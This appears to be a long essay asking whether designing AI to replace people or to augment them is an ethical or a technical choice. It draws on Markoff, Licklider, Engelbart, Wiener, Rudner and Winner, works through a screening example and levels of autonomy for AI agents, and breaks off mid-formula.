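# Is the choice between autonomous AI and AI that augments people an ethical choice or a technical one?

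## Where the claim comes from

Anyone who builds a computer system to do part of a job has to choose which decisions to leave to people and which to give to the machine. Engineers have disagreed about that division since the first interactive computers of the 1960s. Some wanted to build machines that would do the work alone, and others wanted to build machines that would make people better at it. John Markoff (2015) wrote that the choice had become "philosophical and ethical, rather than simply technical" in *The Transhuman Condition*, an extract from his book *Machines of Loving Grace* that *Harper's Magazine* printed that August. He wrote that designers would have to decide whether to design people into or out of the systems that transport them, grow their food, make their goods and entertain them.

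Markoff, who had reported for the *New York Times* since 1988, argued that the choice became an ethical one when the machines began to work. Sensors, processors and storage had become cheap, and researchers had moved from symbolic logic (programs that reason by explicit rules) to statistical methods that learn from data. Earlier, when a robot could barely cross a room, nobody had to justify keeping a person in charge of a car.

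Nor did he deny that the choice has a technical side. He allowed that the two traditions differ partly in their technical approaches, and added that they also imply different ethical stances on how people and machines should relate. His target was the habit of treating the matter as only technical. He once asked an engineer who was building next-generation robots what automation would do to people. "You can't think about that," the engineer told him; one could only do one's best to improve the world for humanity as a whole. (Which is a moral position too, if a thin one.)

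### The terms, with a car as the example

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person did or could do. Cruise control, for example, automates one small part of driving, holding a steady speed. Augmentation means designing a system that helps a person do a task better, or do new tasks, while still directing the work. In 2015, Toyota announced research on a car that would augment its driver, with money for laboratories at MIT and Stanford. Markoff described the idea in a Robohub interview, *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), as a "guardian angel" that watches over someone who is still driving.

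Machine autonomy is the extent to which a system is designed to operate without human involvement. Cruise control has very little, while a car that drives across a city with nobody at the wheel has a great deal. Autonomy here refers only to machines, not to a person's self-government.

Markoff labels the two traditions "AI", which replaces people, and "IA", or intelligence augmentation, which assists them. The labels can mislead, because tools that assist people now run on AI too. Markoff himself told the database researcher Roberto Zicari that one can use AI technologies either to automate or to augment (Zicari 2016, *Machines of Loving Grace. Interview with John Markoff*). In his history, "AI" refers to a research programme and its goal.

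### Two projects down the hall from each other

John McCarthy, the mathematician who coined the term "artificial intelligence", set up the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to build machines with human capabilities, which he thought would take about ten years. Markoff dates the laboratory to 1962 in the *Harper's* extract, but in his magazine essay *The Future of Work* he dates the start of McCarthy's work to 1964. At about the same time, Douglas Engelbart, an electrical engineer, was setting up a group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a military-oriented think tank, to extend what people could do with their own minds.

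Shakey, the robot that stands for the first tradition, was developed at SRI rather than in McCarthy's laboratory, though retellings can suggest otherwise. According to DARPA's *Shakey the Robot*, Charles Rosen of SRI drew up the proposal in 1964, and the Pentagon's research agency began to support it in 1966. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* describes it as the first mobile robot able to perceive and reason about its surroundings. It could plan, find a route and rearrange simple objects. Engelbart's project, the oN-Line System (NLS), was developed at the same institute. Markoff (2024), in *Two computer scientists, two visions*, notes that the Pentagon paid for both McCarthy's laboratory and Engelbart's. The difference between the two traditions did not come from their sponsor or the hardware of the decade.

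Bill Duvall worked on both autonomous machines and software that augments people. He took all the programming courses at Berkeley, dropped out after two years and joined SRI, which put him on the Shakey team. Shakey was a six-foot robot on motorised wheels. According to Markoff, it was kept in a large room with some box-like objects to push around, and it would stand motionless for minutes at a time before it moved. It often broke down or drained its batteries after a few minutes. Disappointed, Duvall moved down the hall to Engelbart's group, which was building software to help small teams organise their work and, Engelbart hoped, think better together than any one member could alone.

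On October 29, 1969, he was at the SRI end of the first transmission over the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. Charley Kline, a programmer in Los Angeles, typed "LOGIN", but only "LO" arrived before the system crashed (Computer History Museum, 2009).

The two camps held some contempt for each other. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, complained after a demonstration that Engelbart was wasting research money on a glorified word processor. Markoff also quotes a story from the writer Kevin Kelly that may well be too neat to be true. In it, Minsky promises to make machines intelligent, even conscious, and Engelbart asks, "What are you going to do for the people?" Kelly says the two men reputedly had this exchange in the 1950s, and notes that engineers who share Engelbart's views are the ones who usually tell it.

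Duvall's move is ambiguous evidence for Markoff's claim. Markoff's own account is that Duvall left a robot that didn't work for an idea that captivated him, and a person could do that without any moral view about machines.

### What Licklider and Engelbart argued

The founding texts of augmentation are less moral in tone than their later reputation suggests. J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider, a psychologist by training, had arrived at this partly by observing himself. In 1957 he recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. Once the graphs were plotted,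 he could see the answer in seconds. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but a division of labour follows fairly directly from what he found, since machines did clerical work well.

He distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In the older one, the machine only extends a person's arm or eye. In the other, automation has fallen short, operators handle whatever the engineers could not mechanise, and "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped". That remark is relevant to Markoff's phrase about designing people in, because a system can include a person without being built around what that person is trying to do.

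Licklider did not claim that the partnership would or should last. He thought it sensible to avoid a quarrel with AI enthusiasts by "conceding dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". His case for keeping people involved depends on a forecast of how their abilities will compare with those of machines, and he gives no separate reason for wanting people to stay in charge.

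Engelbart (1962) came closer to a statement of purpose in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the Air Force. He defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His example was an imaginary architect working at a screen three feet across. The architect enters the survey data, cuts an excavation into a hillside, specifies walls and floors, and looks at the result from the road. The computer "clerk" calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart insisted on improving the whole system, a trained person together with tools, language and methods of working, so a better machine was only one way to get a better result.

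Engelbart thought the work was urgent because humanity's problems were growing in complexity faster than its population or its output, and he believed an enlightened society would pursue any plausible means of coping with them. In a recollection on the Doug Engelbart Institute's site, he described picturing himself at a large display console, an image that began with the radar screens he used to service, and committing his career to the idea within weeks. His decision involved a value judgement about which problems deserve a career. He favoured helping people think, but that isn't in itself an objection to machines that think for them.

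### Wiener's moral problem

The moral vocabulary came earlier, from Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines, in 1948. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he recalled deciding to abandon secrecy and seek the greatest publicity, so that everyone would hear of the dangers as well as the possibilities. He wrote to American labour leaders to warn them about their members' jobs. In his popular 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted that demand for purely repetitive factory labour would end abruptly and for good.

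Wiener wrote an essay in 1949 that went unpublished at the time. Markoff later reported on it in the *New York Times*, and the website BeyondTHC reposts the relevant passage. In it, Wiener foresaw an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if the new machines were combined with the low value that the factory system already placed on human beings. He thus blamed a value judgment, which people could change. Of all the early material, this is the closest to what Markoff would say in 2015.

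In his best-known paper on the subject, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener makes a different argument. He begins by attacking the belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, programs that learned to play checkers could beat the person who had programmed them. Machines also act faster than people can follow, so human criticism may be ineffective "until long after it is relevant". For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt from making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

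Wiener then made a comparison with slavery, explicitly calling the problem a moral one. He set aside the usual objection, that slavery is cruel, and argued that the slaveholder wants contradictory things. The slave should be intelligent enough to help and also wholly obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". In the same way, the more capable a machine is, the less its owner can count on directing it.

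To remedy this, Wiener wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance. That partly supports Markoff, since it makes the designer answerable for more than output. But an engineer who accepts the premise that people are too slow to supervise a machine may conclude either that the machine should be slower or that people should not be supervising it.

McCarthy said he had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" to set his work apart from Wiener's. In Markoff's account on Robohub, McCarthy thought cybernetics leaned too far towards analogue machines, and he found Wiener bombastic and a bore. Markoff presents this as a philosophical tension at the root of the field, but the reasons he reports are a technical preference and a personal dislike.

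### Winograd and the later dispute

Terry Winograd's departure from AI is important to Markoff's story because Winograd had been one of the field's successes. As a graduate student at MIT in the 1960s, he worked on software that could converse with people. In the 1980s he joined seminars at Berkeley with the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, who persuaded him that intelligent machines had real limits. He left the field partly for that reason. Later, at Stanford, he advised a student named Larry Page to work on web search. Page's ranking algorithm pooled people's existing judgements about what was worth reading, and Markoff suggests it may be the most powerful example of augmentation in history.

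On this account, Winograd was motivated by a belief about what machines could do. This is the same kind of belief as Licklider's, and better machines could change it. But his values do show in a strategy+business profile, *Siri Who Is Terry Winograd*, which describes him as caring deeply about using AI to augment human capabilities and not to supplant them. He also came to doubt that the divide he had crossed, between AI and human-computer interaction, was the one that mattered. *Shifting viewpoints* (Winograd, 2006) acknowledges that people often describe the two fields as opposed camps, but argues that a deeper contrast, between a rationalistic and a design-centred way of working, cuts across both.

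By the 1990s, some of the argument had shifted from what machines could do to who should be in control. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, recalls a series of public debates with Pattie Maes of MIT in 1997. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they knew a user's interests. Shneiderman wanted users to understand and control their software in order, he said, to preserve human agency, meaning a person's capacity to form intentions, act on them and shape the result. Better software would not resolve his objection to autonomous agents and might strengthen it.

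### Who decides?

Markoff has said repeatedly that the outcome is open, writing in *The Future of Work* that "nothing is inevitable." Markoff (2015) writes in *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?* that the engineers and hackers who design these systems have the power to reshape society. He told Zicari that computer system designers "are the ones who will decide" what the technology does and whether it replaces people or augments them.

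At the end of the *Harper's* extract, he writes instead that decisions about implementing technology are made "largely on the basis of profitability and efficiency", and that it would be truly remarkable if a Silicon Valley company turned down a profitable technology for ethical reasons. He also observes that performance and cost make it increasingly "rational" (his scare quotes) to design people out.

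These statements conflict. If designers decide, their values matter a great deal, but if companies build whatever is most profitable, an engineer's preference for augmentation may make no difference to what ships. Part of the conflict goes away if "designer" means whoever sets the division of control, whether an engineer or a company, because a company that chooses by profit is still choosing. Markoff seems to have meant something like this, since he follows the remark about profitability with a call for "a new moral calculus". But the call makes sense only if companies could choose differently and survive, and he does not show that they could. When Zicari asked whether giants such as IBM, Apple and Google dictate the direction of technology anyway, Markoff pointed to recent public commitments by Google, IBM and Microsoft to the safe use of AI, but a company can keep such a commitment and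 still replace every driver it employs. He also favoured regulation where human safety is at stake, which would give governments some of the decision.

Replacing people is not always the most profitable choice. Markoff told Robohub that Toyota had once pushed towards fully automated assembly lines, then began putting people back because an automated line may be very reliable but doesn't improve, while skilled workers notice ways to improve it. Toyota didn't need a moral reason to do that. Augmentation doesn't always keep people in work, though. By 2024 Markoff was writing that it too "foretells a world in which fewer humans are necessary", and that the two traditions might be merging.

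Two rival answers to Markoff start from points he concedes. One is that engineering constrains the choice, since performance, speed and safety may leave a designer only one acceptable way to divide control between person and machine. A reader commenting under Zicari's interview made this argument about Google's car, claiming that the company had removed the steering wheel after finding that people could not always stay in the loop. The other answer is economic, and holds that several designs may work but competition selects the cheapest, whatever the designers would have preferred.

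## What makes a design choice ethical rather than technical

When Markoff called the choice between designing people in and designing them out "philosophical and ethical", he could have meant any of four things:

- The choice has moral effects, because people end up better or worse off, or with more or less say over their lives.
- Technical facts do not settle the choice, because more than one design works and no further measurement would tell the designer which to build.
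- Designers make the choice on moral grounds, building one system and not another because they think it right.
- Moral reasons should outweigh cost and performance when they conflict.

A person can hold one of these views without the others. Suppose only a sealed, fully automatic line can make a certain vaccine safely. Installing it puts forty packers out of work, which is clearly a moral effect, but the factory has no other safe way to make the vaccine. A programmer choosing between two equally fast sorting routines does have a choice that the technical facts leave open, but neither option changes anyone's life. Motives are also separate from effects, since a company that never thinks about the packers does them the same harm as one that agonises over them.

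Markoff believes the choice has moral effects. He described Google's driverless car as "replacing human agency and intelligence with a machine", and he said the same advances in machine learning had led to both new drugs and more government surveillance. He also believes that the technology leaves room for choice. In his account, Google went back and forth between products that assist people, such as the Google Glass headset, and products that replace them.

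Markoff denies that designers choose on moral grounds. He thinks profit usually decides, and that AI researchers had until recently ignored the ethics of systems they considered "merely powerful tools". His argument therefore isn't weakened by the fact that engineers rarely think about ethics at work, because he is criticizing them for exactly that.

It is harder to tell whether he thinks moral reasons should take priority. His call for a new moral calculus and his remark to Zicari that designers of intelligent systems "do have ethical responsibilities" suggest that moral reasons should count for more than they do now. Neither implies that they should always outweigh cost, which would be hard to defend because a hospital that ignores cost treats fewer patients.

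### The argument in four premises

Markoff never sets out his claim step by step. But the two views he does hold, that the choice has moral effects and that technical facts leave it open, can be put together into an argument:

1. More than one division of control between person and machine is feasible.
2. Cost and competition do not leave only one of them open.
3. The feasible designs differ in their effects on human agency, responsibility and dignity.
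4. Technical facts alone cannot settle a choice between options that differ in this way.

Therefore the choice is an ethical one.

A design choice is "ethical" here if whoever makes it has to make a value judgement on a matter of moral importance, whether or not they notice. A value judgement is a judgement about what is good, right or worth a given sacrifice. The conclusion doesn't determine which option to choose. An engineer could accept all four premises and still decide that a driverless lorry is worth what the driver would lose.

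If premise 1 or premise 2 were false, there would be nothing to choose between, as in the vaccine factory, where the packers may deserve help but nobody wronged them by picking the wrong design. If premise 3 were false, choosing a division of control would be a technical choice, like choosing a sorting routine. Those three premises depend on evidence about particular systems, markets and people, and later sections test them. Premise 4 is about what evidence can and cannot do, so it can be examined before that evidence.

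### How sure is sure enough?

The simplest defence of premise 4 is that even once we know the facts about each design's results, someone still has to decide which result is better. An engineer may accept this and still hold that value judgments are not part of engineering, because the customer or manager decides what is wanted and the engineer works out how to deliver it.

Scientists once gave much the same reply about their own work, and Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, tried to show that this reply fails. He first rejected the usual arguments on his own side as "utterly too frail". These were that somebody must decide to do science at all, that scientists choose which problems to study, and that scientists have prejudices. A defender of value-free science can answer that both decisions come before the science starts, and that prejudice is a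 fault to be minimized.

Rudner argued that because no hypothesis is ever completely verified, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that the chain reaction would not spread out of control, and whether any of them had asked themselves the question in that form.

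The judgement is easy to see in statistics. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a chance of about one in twenty of finding an effect when there is none. The textbook that Rudner cites lists three commonly used levels, with the remark that there is "nothing sacred" about them.

Philosophers call this inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas explains in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that earlier philosophers had separated the discovery of an idea, which a scientist's culture and temperament might influence, from its justification, which was supposed to depend only on reason and evidence. Rudner threatened this separation by finding a value judgement in justification. Douglas did much to revive his argument, but she also limits it. Values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but wanting a result is not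 evidence for it. The same limit applies to engineers, so a designer's wish that radiologists keep their jobs is not evidence that the scanner misses tumours.

The standard objection to Rudner's argument is that scientists needn't accept any hypothesis. They can report that a hypothesis is 93 per cent probable and let someone else decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that reporting this probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 93 per cent, so the scientist still accepts a hypothesis. This reply may be too quick, since a small error in a reported probability doesn't by itself harm anyone. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that the argument is flawed, but rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. Bruce Wavell allows that ethical considerations sometimes determine whether people accept a hypothesis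 for social or medical purposes, but he thinks Rudner has shown nothing about science done purely to advance knowledge.

Wavell's concession is enough for the argument about design, because design is applied work. An alarm or a car's automatic brake either activates or doesn't, so somebody has to set the point at which it does.

### Ten missed diseases or fifteen

A hypothetical hospital is choosing between two designs for a system to screen 10,000 people for a disease.

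| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases missed | 10 | 15 |
| False alarms | 200 | 100 |
| Total errors | 210 | 115 |
| Correct results | 97.9% | 98.85% |

An engineer whose instructions were to maximise accuracy would choose B. But accuracy in this sense counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, and hardly anyone believes that. To do better, call the harm of one miss *m* and the harm of one false alarm *f*. Design A then does harm of 10*m* + 200*f*, and design B does harm of 15*m* + 100*f*. A is the better design when

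10*m* + 200*f* < 15*m* + 100*f*

which simplifies to 100*f* < 5*m*, or *m* > 20*f*. Design A catches five more diseases at the price of a hundred more false alarms, so it is better only if one miss is worse than 20 false alarms.

Engineers can measure the four error counts precisely, but they can't determine from the machines whether a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Medical research would help a lot. It might show that a miss shortens a patient's life by three years on average, and that a false alarm leads to a biopsy and two weeks of worry. Most people would then pick A at once. They would still be judging that three years of one person's life outweigh a biopsy and two weeks of worry for each of twenty people, but the judgement is so easy that it feels like a matter of fact. If the disease were instead a slow cancer that most patients would never have noticed, the judgement would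 be hard, even though both machines worked exactly as before.

Adding up the harms is itself a moral step. Missed diseases harm people who are ill, while false alarms harm people who are healthy, so choosing A protects one group by exposing the other to more harm. A miss may also be much worse for a patient of 40 than for one of 85, in which case no single ratio is right for everybody.

Inductive risk matters only when there is a trade-off between kinds of error. If A missed fewer diseases than B and also raised fewer false alarms, nobody would have to weigh one kind of error against the other. The evidence on accuracy, covered later in this report, bears on how often real autonomous systems do better on both counts.

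A bigger limit of the example is that both designs could be fully automatic, so it doesn't address the division of control. Suppose instead that design A reports its results straight to patients, while B passes every case to a doctor, who decides. The hospital still has to compare the errors, but it must also decide how much it values having a doctor in charge who can consider the patient's circumstances and give reasons when asked. If *d* is that value for all 10,000 patients together, A is better only when 5*m* > 100*f* + *d*.

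An engineer who leaves *d* out of the calculation has set it at zero. Zero could be the right figure. Some patients might not care who decides, and some might prefer the machine. But the error counts don't show that it is zero, any more than they show that it is large. (Whether there is anything real for *d* to stand for is what premise 3 is about.)

A designer could try to hand the weighing over to someone else. The system might display a probability for each patient and let the doctor choose the threshold. This is augmentation, and it's sensible if the doctor knows things about the patient that the designer doesn't. But the designer still influences the decision by picking the default setting, which a busy doctor may never change. More generally, a designer who divides control between people and machines is also deciding who gets to make value judgements like this one.

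### Are the values in the machine?

The AI researchers who thought of their systems as merely powerful tools had support from the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who in 2014 defended the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. As Miller explains in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt argued that if technological objects contained values in any interesting sense, we should be able to identify those values by examining the objects. Since we can't, he concluded that the objects either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense. He gave the example of a road bridge, in which we find bricks, stones and pavement, and asked where the values are and "do they have colors?" Pitt took a value to be someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of the kind that moves people to act, and a bridge doesn't endorse anything.

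Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes about two hundred overpasses on Long Island's parkways, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, when buses were twelve feet tall. Winner's source was Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road and park system between the 1920s and the 1970s. According to Caro, Moses specified low bridges to keep buses off his parkways, and so keep poor and black New Yorkers away from his park at Jones Beach, an effect the bridges continued to have after he was gone.

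Winner's story about Moses's bridges may not be true. Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, writes that it "turns out to be counterfactual". Caro had relied on interviews, and a planner he quoted was remembering events from almost half a century earlier. Later writers embellished Winner's account, calling Moses an architect and the parkways the only roads to the beach. Joerges also reports the sociologist Steve Woolgar's complaint that Winner treated one disputed account of the bridges' effects as settled fact. Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, placed the bridges among their field's "urban legends". Joerges, in *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), protested that they had misunderstood him and that he had not aimed to disprove Winner's account of Moses.

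Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that the history hardly matters to the philosophical dispute. Pitt claimed that objects *cannot* embody values, so an imaginary racist bridge refutes him as well as a real one. The logic is right, but it doesn't help Markoff much, because his claim is about systems that companies actually build.

In one of Winner's less famous cases, Cyrus McCormick II put pneumatic moulding machines into his Chicago reaper factory in the mid-1880s, at a cost of about $500,000. The machines, operated by unskilled workers, made worse castings than the old process at a higher cost. McCormick had bought them to break the skilled moulders' union, not for efficiency, and by the time he abandoned them after three years, they had helped him destroy it.

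Another of Winner's cases resembles the choice between automation and augmentation. The historian David Noble studied two ways of automating machine tools. With record/playback, a machinist made the first part by hand and the tool repeated the recorded movements. With numerical control, a programmer wrote the instructions, usually away from the shop floor. The two methods used similar basic electronic and mechanical parts, but the choice between them greatly affected how much power managers and workers had.

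A design choice can be an ethical one even if nobody intended harm. The mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s, cut costs by roughly five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost over $50,000, so only large growers could use one. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who thought the developers had plotted this. He similarly blames long neglect, more than anyone's intention, for buses and buildings that shut out disabled people. The growers who went out of business lost as much as they would have if someone had planned it, so the argument doesn't depend on the claim that designers choose on moral grounds.

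Heyndels thinks values can be in the machine itself, and argues that Pitt leaves out an artefact's function, which is half of what it is. Unlike a lump of rock, a hammer has a function as well as a mass and a shape, so it can be a bad hammer. Someone who describes a city bench with anti-homeless spikes only by its dimensions has missed what the spikes are for. A post published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) discusses a different argument, from the philosopher David Morrow. Technologies make some actions easier and others harder, and he takes this as enough to show that they aren't always neutral. Morrow's argument seems simpler, because it provides the kind of effect premise 3 requires without having to locate a value in the bridge.

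The dispute matters less to premise 4 than it first appears, because Pitt accepts what the premise requires and uses Rudner's argument himself. Miller illustrates that argument with a concrete ceiling that engineers can cast by a trusted method or by a much cheaper new one. How sure they must be that the new method is safe depends on how they weigh safety against money, and the finished ceiling reflects that weighing. Pitt agrees that engineers make value judgements of this kind, but adds that people make them in all their decisions, so technology is not a special case.

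Pitt therefore denies that finished objects contain values, while premise 4 is about choosing between objects that nobody has built yet, so one can accept both. An engineer who says "it's only a tool" may be right about the tool, but it doesn't follow that the choice to build it was based on facts alone.

### When everybody wants the same thing

If everyone at the hospital shares the goal of catching the disease, it can seem that only technical work remains and that talk of ethics just slows it down.

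There is something in this. A technical question is one that facts and calculation can settle once the goal is fixed, so a precise enough goal does turn the rest into a technical question. If the patients, the doctors and the hospital had all agreed that a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, and that nothing else matters, then A would simply be the correct answer. An engineer who called an ethics meeting about it would be wasting people's time. (The value judgement would still be there. They would have made it already, in agreeing on the 30.)

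Agreement is rarely that specific. People agree that catching disease is good and false alarms are bad, but they disagree about how many false alarms to accept for each case caught, and only that number decides between A and B. Similarly, everybody favours safe roads, but that goal doesn't settle how much delay to accept for a given reduction in crashes, or how to weigh passengers against pedestrians.

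It also matters who counts as "everybody". The growers who bought tomato harvesters and the researchers who developed them could agree that cheaper harvesting was good. Farmworkers did not share in the benefit, and when Winner was writing, a legal aid group was suing the university on behalf of farmworkers and others. The group argued that officials were spending public money on research that helped a few private interests and harmed farmworkers, small farmers and consumers.

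Sometimes the shared goal is just to keep a system running well. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships require strict authority no matter who owns them, because the machinery has to run on time. Winner doubted that this was a purely factual claim. He wanted to weigh "the moral claims of practical necessity" against others, such as a right of workers to help run their factory, and he noticed how easily people dismiss those with "Fine, but that's no way to run a railroad." He is right that running the railway smoothly is one goal among several, but passengers also have a strong moral claim to arrive safely. Winner accepted that some technologies leave no latitude, such as the atomic bomb, which needs a rigid chain of command under any government, and Premise 1 would fail for a system like that.

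### Is the size of a bolt an ethical question?

The University of California argued in its defense that accepting the charges "would require elimination of all research with any potential practical application". Behind that reply is a general worry that if affecting people makes a technical decision ethical, it's hard to think of one that isn't. Some people willingly accept this. Northeastern University, on a page about designing technology with values in mind, describes all software and hardware as the result of decisions "big and small" that express their makers' values.

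A 10-millimetre bolt is lighter and cheaper than a 12-millimetre one, and a little more likely to shear. An engineer who picks the smaller one has decided that it is safe enough, and by Rudner's argument that is a value judgement. But if choosing a bolt is an ethical choice, then everything Markoff has told the makers of driverless cars applies equally to that engineer. This is Pitt's charge of triviality again, and it is fair.

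Choosing a bolt does involve a value judgement, and a serious one if the bolt holds up a bridge. The engineer seldom notices because the committee that wrote the published standard made that judgement years ago, when it set the safety margin. Rudner's drug and belt buckles are related in the same way, with identical logic but very different stakes. So a choice can be ethical to a greater or lesser degree and technical at the same time. Markoff's phrase "rather than simply technical" allows for this.

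The useful question is then how much of a given choice is moral. Two bolts may differ in the risk they carry, but neither takes a decision away from anyone or makes it harder to say who is responsible for an accident. If premise 3 is true, designs that divide control differently do both. Designers also have no settled standard for *d*, as they do for the strength of a bolt, so they can't rely on a committee having thought about what it should be.

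Some of these choices are also hard to undo. Winner thought that designers have by far the most latitude when they first introduce a technology, before people have invested money in it and formed habits around it. Miller uses the same point against Pitt, arguing that values built into objects aren't trivial because they can outlast the people who held them. His example is the New York subway. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would require digging on a huge scale. Software can be hard to replace too. Miller notes that in 2016 computers from the 1970s, running on eight-inch floppy disks, still controlled the American nuclear arsenal. To reverse a decision to let its radiologists go, a hospital would have to hire radiologists again as well as change its software.

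Much automation raises no ethical question worth arguing about. A thermostat turns on the boiler without anyone's approval, and the householder loses only the chore of doing it by hand.

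## Whether autonomy and augmentation are separate options

Markoff wrote of designing people into systems or out of them, as though designers had only two options. Most real systems are in between, like a car with cruise control. That makes premise 1 (that more than one division of control is feasible) look easy to defend, but it also lets a critic say that Markoff posed a false choice, since a designer can have some of both.

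### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers had a graded scale decades before Markoff wrote. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT were studying how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, and they listed ten ways to share a decision between a person and a computer. In simplified form:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
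3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
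10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Levels 2 to 4 are clearly augmentation, since the person still decides and acts, and level 10 is full machine autonomy. The levels in between are harder to classify. The only difference between levels 5 and 6 is that if the person does nothing, the computer waits at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. An operator who is watching closely may hardly notice this difference, but it matters a lot when the operator has stepped away.

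One number per system is still too coarse, because a task contains several kinds of work. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers grade automation separately for four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. In the hypothetical screening hospital, a machine might take the images, a program might score them without help, a doctor might make every decision, and software might book the follow-up appointments. The hospital would have automated three of the four stages, and the doctor would arguably be as much in charge of the diagnosis as before, though a doctor who sees only a score depends heavily on whoever wrote the program.

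### One request, five divisions of control

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a newer scale for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. An agent's level depends on the role left to its user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

To show that these roles don't depend on the technology, they imagine one agent with the same model, tools and computer in every case. The user always makes the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

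As an operator, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when she opens a search engine and completions when she opens a code editor, but it carries out only what she has asked for or approved.

As a collaborator, she gets a draft plan, edits it and divides up the work. She might give the agent the reading and summarising and keep the hypotheses and data analysis for herself. They both write in a shared document, and she can take over any of the agent's work whenever she wants.

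A consultant has less control. The agent plans and does the work, and prompts her for opinions, such as which literature to explore further. She can pause it, comment and ask for changes, but she may not be able to take over or edit its output freely.

As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck, perhaps at a login screen, or needs her permission for its next step. The agent picks the datasets itself. Before writing the report, it asks her to confirm the format it has chosen, a casual document in bullet points. At the previous level, it might have asked what she wanted from the report.

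As an observer, she receives a finished report with code and figures. She can read a log of what the agent did and shut it off in an emergency, but she cannot otherwise influence the work.

This thought experiment makes it hard to claim that the choice of model determines how control is divided between the user and the agent. But nobody built the five agents and compared their reports, so it doesn't show whether all five would be good enough to use. What the user gains also depends on their role. An operator will learn a fair amount about the economics of AI while working on the report, whereas an observer will just receive the finished report.

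### Can a designer set autonomy apart from capability?

Feng and colleagues call autonomy "a deliberate design decision", separate from what an agent is capable of. They argue that a capable agent can be required to consult its user before each action, and a limited one can run unattended if its job is narrow enough. An agent that can only call a calculator, for instance, might process thousands of sums with no one watching.

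This is more convincing for adding human input than for removing it. A designer can make any capable agent stop and ask. A designer can just as easily let a weak agent run alone, but it will do a hard task badly.

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) argue that in public bodies and other regulated settings, an agent's designer has to limit what it can reach to what the model can handle reliably, because the more an agent works alone, the fewer chances a person has to correct it. They also argue that a stronger model can make it safe for a person to only observe, where a weaker one would need the person's approval.

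In one of their cases, a public organisation sorts incoming documents and forwards each one by email to the responsible department. The designers could have an expert confirm every classification before the email went out. As the classifier improved, they dropped that step and sent the expert only the low-confidence classifications. Safin and Balta explain that the expected number of misdirected items had fallen below the threshold that justified checking everything. Better software reduced the number of mistakes, but it couldn't determine that threshold, just as the error counts couldn't determine it for the hospital.

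Consultation also costs time, and a little arithmetic shows how capability affects the trade. Suppose an agent gets 2 per cent of its steps wrong, a mistake takes an hour to fix, and a person who checks a step catches half the mistakes. An average check then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds. If checking takes 20 seconds, it is worth doing. With a better model that gets only 0.5 per cent of steps wrong, the same check saves 9 seconds and isn't. In general, if *p* is the chance of a mistake, *q* the share that a person catches, *h* the harm of a mistake and *t* the cost of looking, a check pays when

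*p* × *q* × *h* > *t*

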